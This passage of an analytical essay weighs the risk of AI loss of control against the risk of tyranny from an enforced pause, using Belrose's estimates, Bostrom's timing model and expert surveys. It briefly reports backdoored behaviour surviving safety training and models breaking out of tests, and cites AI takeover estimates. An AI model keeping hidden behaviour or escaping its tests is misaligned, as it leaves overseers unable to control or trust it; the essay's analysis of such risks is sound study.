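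Openness might remove some of the pressure to race. Gan calculates that if every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research. But foreign rivals and anyone else could also read the discoveries, so dangerous abilities could reach the small groups that worry Bostrom.

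Competing companies offer less protection against their own government. The leading American developers all obey American law, and in 2026 export controls were enough to make Anthropic suspend two of its models for weeks. A president who took control of the industry would face no domestic rival with comparable AI, however many companies there had been, so only other countries could resist. Anyone relying on competition to prevent a world dictatorship therefore needs China, or another power outside Washington's control, to stay close behind the United States in AI. That is hard to combine with a policy of keeping China as far behind as possible.

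## How the risks compare

In September 2023, researchers and campaigners debated an AI pause on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do good as effectively as they can. They all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would make the world safer. In a short exchange, commenters gave numerical estimates of both dangers.

### Belrose and Manheim

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability research at the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, opposed a pause on two grounds. The first was that governments would probably never agree on a global pause, and a pause in only some countries would push research into places with looser rules. The second was that a successful global pause would, Belrose expected, need a world government, which might become a permanent tyranny.

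In a comment on 21 September, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if the efforts succeeded, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%. David Manheim, who had called for international regulation of AI in the same debate, replied that day that "the efforts" could mean very different things, from a new world body with military powers that stopped AI chip production to an ordinary treaty under which several countries carried out inspections. Belrose answered on 24 September that the estimate included some chance of an ordinary treaty. But Belrose thought a pause would very likely need global governance, and saw that as the main route to tyranny.

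Belrose's estimate of the chance of tyranny depends heavily on a claim that Hanson also makes, that serious limits on AI require a world government. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose tyranny has a 42% chance under a world government and a 5% chance under an ordinary treaty. If a successful pause has an 80% chance of needing a world government, the overall chance of tyranny is about 35%, as Belrose estimated. If it has only a 20% chance, the overall chance is about 12%.

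Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Manheim pointed to nuclear treaties that had not led to tyranny, and added the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These examples don't show that an ordinary treaty would still be enough once dangerous AI became cheap.

Belrose didn't explain the 30–40%. The essay cites Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* on the danger of tyranny, but Barnett's estimate of 10–50% was for a pause that lasts too long. Caplan estimated a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism if the number of countries fell to one, which is closer to the risk Belrose had in mind.

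The 1–2% estimate has more argument behind it. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Belrose argued that if a model secretly planned to kill people, training would almost surely weaken the plan, because plotting doesn't help a model earn better ratings. Rafael Harth, another commenter, objected that training might only teach the AI to play a nicer character. Later evidence gives this objection some support. In 2024, standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately put into Anthropic's models, and in 2026 models broke out of tests without anyone wanting them to. An estimate of 1–2% now looks too low, but we can't work out the right number from these incidents.

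### Working the sum

The simplest comparison assumes that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, that an enforced pause removes all risk of losing control of AI, and that a race cannot end in tyranny. At the midpoints of Belrose's ranges, the race has a 1.5% chance of disaster and the pause has a 35% chance, about 23 times as high.

Many people put the danger of AI far above 1.5%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, more than 95% from Yudkowsky and 10–25% from Amodei, whose figure includes deliberate misuse. The table uses some of these figures and two invented ones: a 15% chance that the race itself leads to tyranny and the 12% chance of tyranny from the treaty example.

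| Inputs | Chance of disaster in a race | Chance of disaster with an enforced pause | Safer course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose's figures | 1.5% | 35% | Race |
| Loss of control at 25% | 25% | 35% | Race |
| Loss of control at 50% | 50% | 35% | Pause |
| Loss of control at 25%, plus 15% for tyranny from the race (invented) | 40% | 35% | Pause |
| Loss of control at 1.5%, plus 15% for tyranny from the race (invented) | 16.5% | 35% | Race |
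| Loss of control at 25%, with 12% for tyranny from the pause (invented) | 25% | 12% | Pause |

Belrose's conclusion still holds when we include the risk that the race leads to tyranny, unless the chance of that exceeds 33.5%. For someone who puts the chance of losing control at 25%, the comparison is much closer, and a modest change to either estimate of tyranny reverses the answer.

The result also depends on how much danger the pause removes. If it only halved a 50% chance of losing control, the total would be 25% plus 35%, or 60%, and the race would be safer again. Belrose thought a pause might even increase the danger, because AI abilities could jump suddenly when it ended, which Matthew Barnett also feared. At the rate chips had been improving, the same money would buy sixteen times as much computing power after ten years.

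Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated a much larger benefit from cooperation. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and at 75% with almost no effort to prevent one. A reduction that large would outweigh even a 35% chance of tyranny. But companies also try much harder to make AI safe in the cooperative scenario, so a treaty would account for only part of the difference.

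### Adding a rival and a limited agreement

A fuller comparison includes rule by a rival and a third course, a limited agreement that restrains the most dangerous work while letting AI development continue. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team described an ambitious version of such an agreement. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises their scenario, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment and spreading power widely.

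For each course, let *C* be the chance of losing control, *T* the chance of lasting tyranny and *R* the chance of rule by a rival. The weight *w* is how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. The expected loss is then

*C* + *w*(*T* + *R*)

This comparison treats every loss of control as extinction and rule by a rival as no better than any other tyranny. Both assumptions are pessimistic, because some people might survive under AI rule, and a rival might govern mildly or lose power later.

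All the percentages in the next table are invented. They describe someone who is fairly worried about AI and somewhat worried about governments.

| Course | *C* | *T* | *R* | Loss if *w* = 0.5 | Loss if *w* = 1 | Loss if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 10% | 5% | 27.5 | 35 | 50 |
| Mutual pause | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| Limited agreement | 14% | 7% | 5% | 20 | 26 | 38 |

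The pause is best if tyranny is at most about as bad as extinction, and the limited agreement is best if tyranny is clearly worse. The race beats the pause only if tyranny is more than three times as bad as extinction, and it never beats the limited agreement. With *w* fixed at 1, other changes have these effects:

| Change | Race | Mutual pause | Limited agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 25 | 26 |
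| Loss of control is 50% in a race, and proportionally higher elsewhere | 65 | 32.5 | 47 |
| Loss of control is 2% in a race, and proportionally lower elsewhere | 17 | 20.5 | 13.4 |
| Tyranny under the pause is 35% | 35 | 45 | 26 |
| Inspections fail, and rule by a rival under the pause is 20% | 35 | 40 | 26 |
| Loss of control is 2% in a race, and tyranny under the limited agreement is 12% | 17 | 20.5 | 18.4 |

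The limited agreement does well partly because it is less likely than a race to end in tyranny under the invented figures. Audits might make a coup harder, but a critic could reasonably deny that they would help that much. The race ranks first only in the last row, where AI is fairly safe and even a light agreement makes tyranny more likely. Someone who opposes all coordination has to believe that conditions are roughly like these, or that even a light agreement would put a rival in charge.

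Scott Alexander would change the inputs differently. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), he calls it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship here, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. He expects public support for a ban to disappear once it interferes with people's laptops. But he also counts a danger that the table omits, the risk of going without AI. He puts the chance that a world without AI ends in death or steep decline within 100 years at more than 50%, and the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%.

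That second number is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a short pause. If a 50% risk were spread evenly over a century, a five-year pause would carry about a 3.4% risk. Alexander thinks the decline would take generations to become a crisis, which would make the risk during those five years even lower. He concludes that short, carefully designed pauses could still be worthwhile.

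### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, examines how long a pause should last in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. The paper counts only the interests of people already alive.

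In the simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

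Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The risk begins at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best number of years to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the answer is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

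| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because people gain little from waiting on very slow research while some of them die, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary. Even a long wait can end with a large risk. In the 9.4-year case, the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

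In Bostrom's more complicated models, giving less weight to distant years of life usually lengthens the recommended wait before launch, while expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. Giving priority to the old, sick and poor also shortens it, since they have less to lose and less time left. He thinks safety research would go fastest just after AI became capable enough to launch, because researchers could then test the real system. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years.

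None of these models includes tyranny. Bostrom discusses it separately, in a list of fourteen ways a pause could go wrong. In one, governments build a strong apparatus to enforce the pause and the world becomes more totalitarian. In another, they exempt national security from the pause, which moves AI work into the military and makes a coup easier.

Bostrom thinks the danger depends on who does the pausing. If the leading company pauses, no new enforcement is needed and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, but current leads last only months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of militarisation and coups. An international ban with no military exemption might avoid those problems, but enforcing it could eventually lead to global totalitarianism, and if the ban outlived its purpose, AI development could not continue in any country. He suggests that the United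 States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

A crude way to add tyranny to his formula is to assume that each year of waiting brings a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, and that people consider this as bad as death. Both assumptions are invented. The yearly danger before launch then rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait shrinks from 9.4 years to 6.8. If it starts at 20%, the best wait shrinks from eight months to nothing. In this model, a danger of tyranny would therefore shorten pauses, but it would rule them out only when the AI risk was already fairly low.

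The mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it ignores future generations and most of what living people want apart from their own well-being. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life, though he cites no survey. He also wants a solid majority of the world's people to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. One could also demand majority consent for a world authority that banned superintelligence.

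Another critic pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. It therefore implies that it would be acceptable to kill 97% of the population so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would consider monstrous.

Bostrom had anticipated some of this. In a note in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and explains that he left out the effect on humanity's long-term future to keep the paper from growing even longer. That omission matters a great deal, because if future generations count, a delay of even a hundred years is a small loss compared with everything that could follow. A pause is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than it increases the risk of permanent tyranny, after allowing for how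 bad each would be.

### Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction

Ord puts permanent tyranny and extinction in the same category, but that doesn't make them equally bad. People under a tyranny are still alive, and they or their descendants might one day be free. But a cruel enough regime could make their lives worse than not existing.

Suppose a free and flourishing future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. If a future under the regime is worth *v*, and the chance of eventual recovery is *q*, the weight is roughly

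*w* = (1 − *q*)(1 − *v*)

This assumes that the free future after a recovery would be long enough to make the years of tyranny unimportant in comparison. The values of *v* below are illustrative.

| Life under the regime | No recovery | 50% chance of recovery | 90% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good as a free future (*v* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No better than extinction (*v* = 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
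| Much worse than extinction (*v* = −1) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The chance of recovery often matters more than how harsh the regime is, but not always. If a regime tormented people on an enormous scale, *v* could be −20, and the weight would be 2.1 even with a 90% chance of recovery.

A regime can last a very long time without being permanent. If it has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has a 37% chance of surviving for a century but almost no chance of surviving for a thousand years. If AI police and officials reduced that yearly chance to 0.01%, it would have a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

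Tyranny may deserve a lower weight under a pause than under a race, because a real ban would deny a tyrant the AI that makes recovery so unlikely. In the invented example, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.3 for tyranny caused by the pause cuts the pause's score from 25 to 14.5, while the race still scores 35. The lower weight would be a mistake if the enforcers secretly kept advanced AI, or if Caplan is right about states without rivals.

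The comparison also depends on whose interests count. A recovery from tyranny in 300 years would not help anyone alive now, but extinction would kill all of them. Most people who lived under Stalin or Mao wanted to stay alive, so someone who counts only existing people, as Bostrom's paper does, should probably consider most tyrannies less bad than extinction. Whether the tyranny could end should matter much more to someone who cares mainly about future generations.

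Very little research has tried to measure the weight. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, puts both "authoritarian lock-in" and more than a million deaths at the most severe level of its harm scale. A footnote raises the question of whether lock-in should be closer to more than 100 million deaths. Taken literally, that gives a weight of about 1/80, because 100 million is about 1/80 of the world's population. Belrose's 35% chance of tyranny would then count as only 0.4%, and the pause would be better than the race even on Belrose's own probabilities. But the scale was meant to set minimum levels of harm over five years, not to decide how many deaths a permanent loss of freedom is worth.

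### What surveys can add

In late 2025, the experts in the same study estimated the chance that each of several of these dangers would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual, and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
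| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The 18% covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as tyranny, and more than $100 billion in financial losses would be enough to count as a catastrophe, so the figure can't be used in the sum as the chance of tyranny from a race. The risks also overlap, so they can't be added together. The experts expected precautions to reduce both misalignment and the centralisation of power. Reducing one danger therefore does not always mean accepting more of the other, although practical precautions fall well short of a global pause.

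Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary with the question and who answers it. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among an audience at Harvard who were asked nearly the same question before a talk on the subject. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people.

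The choice between the median and the mean of researchers' estimates of extinction risk can change whether the race or a pause looks safer. If a treaty to pause has a 12% chance of causing tyranny, tyranny is as bad as extinction, and the race carries no danger besides extinction, then the race is safer at the median of 5% but the pause is safer at the mean of 16.2%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers about existential risk. Almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers add little evidence about the danger, since the models learned from human writing and many probably learned from the same arguments. The paper also notes that specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, differ about tenfold in their estimates of the risk.

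Few surveys ask about tyranny and extinction together. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked roughly 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms over the next decade or two. The list included an AI lead that lets authoritarian countries impose their values, a dystopia governed by AI, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Both groups thought the existential harms were less likely than most of the others but more damaging. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down.

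People who rated an AI dystopia as especially damaging tended to rate extinction the same way, with a correlation of 0.73 among experts and 0.66 among voters. That fits the idea that both belong in the same class of disaster, but a correlation can't show that people think them equally bad. The survey also suggests that the public does not see international control mainly as a threat. More than half of both experts and voters wanted treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage most of the risks. The question did not mention inspections, a world government or a ban, any of which might have changed the answers.

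Belrose's comparison depends on how likely tyranny would be under an enforced global pause, and none of these surveys asked about that. A better survey would describe a specific treaty, ask the same people how likely each outcome is with and without it, and ask how much of one danger they would accept to avoid another. The answers would still be guesses, because forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, and nobody has ever been able to check a prediction about permanent tyranny or human extinction.
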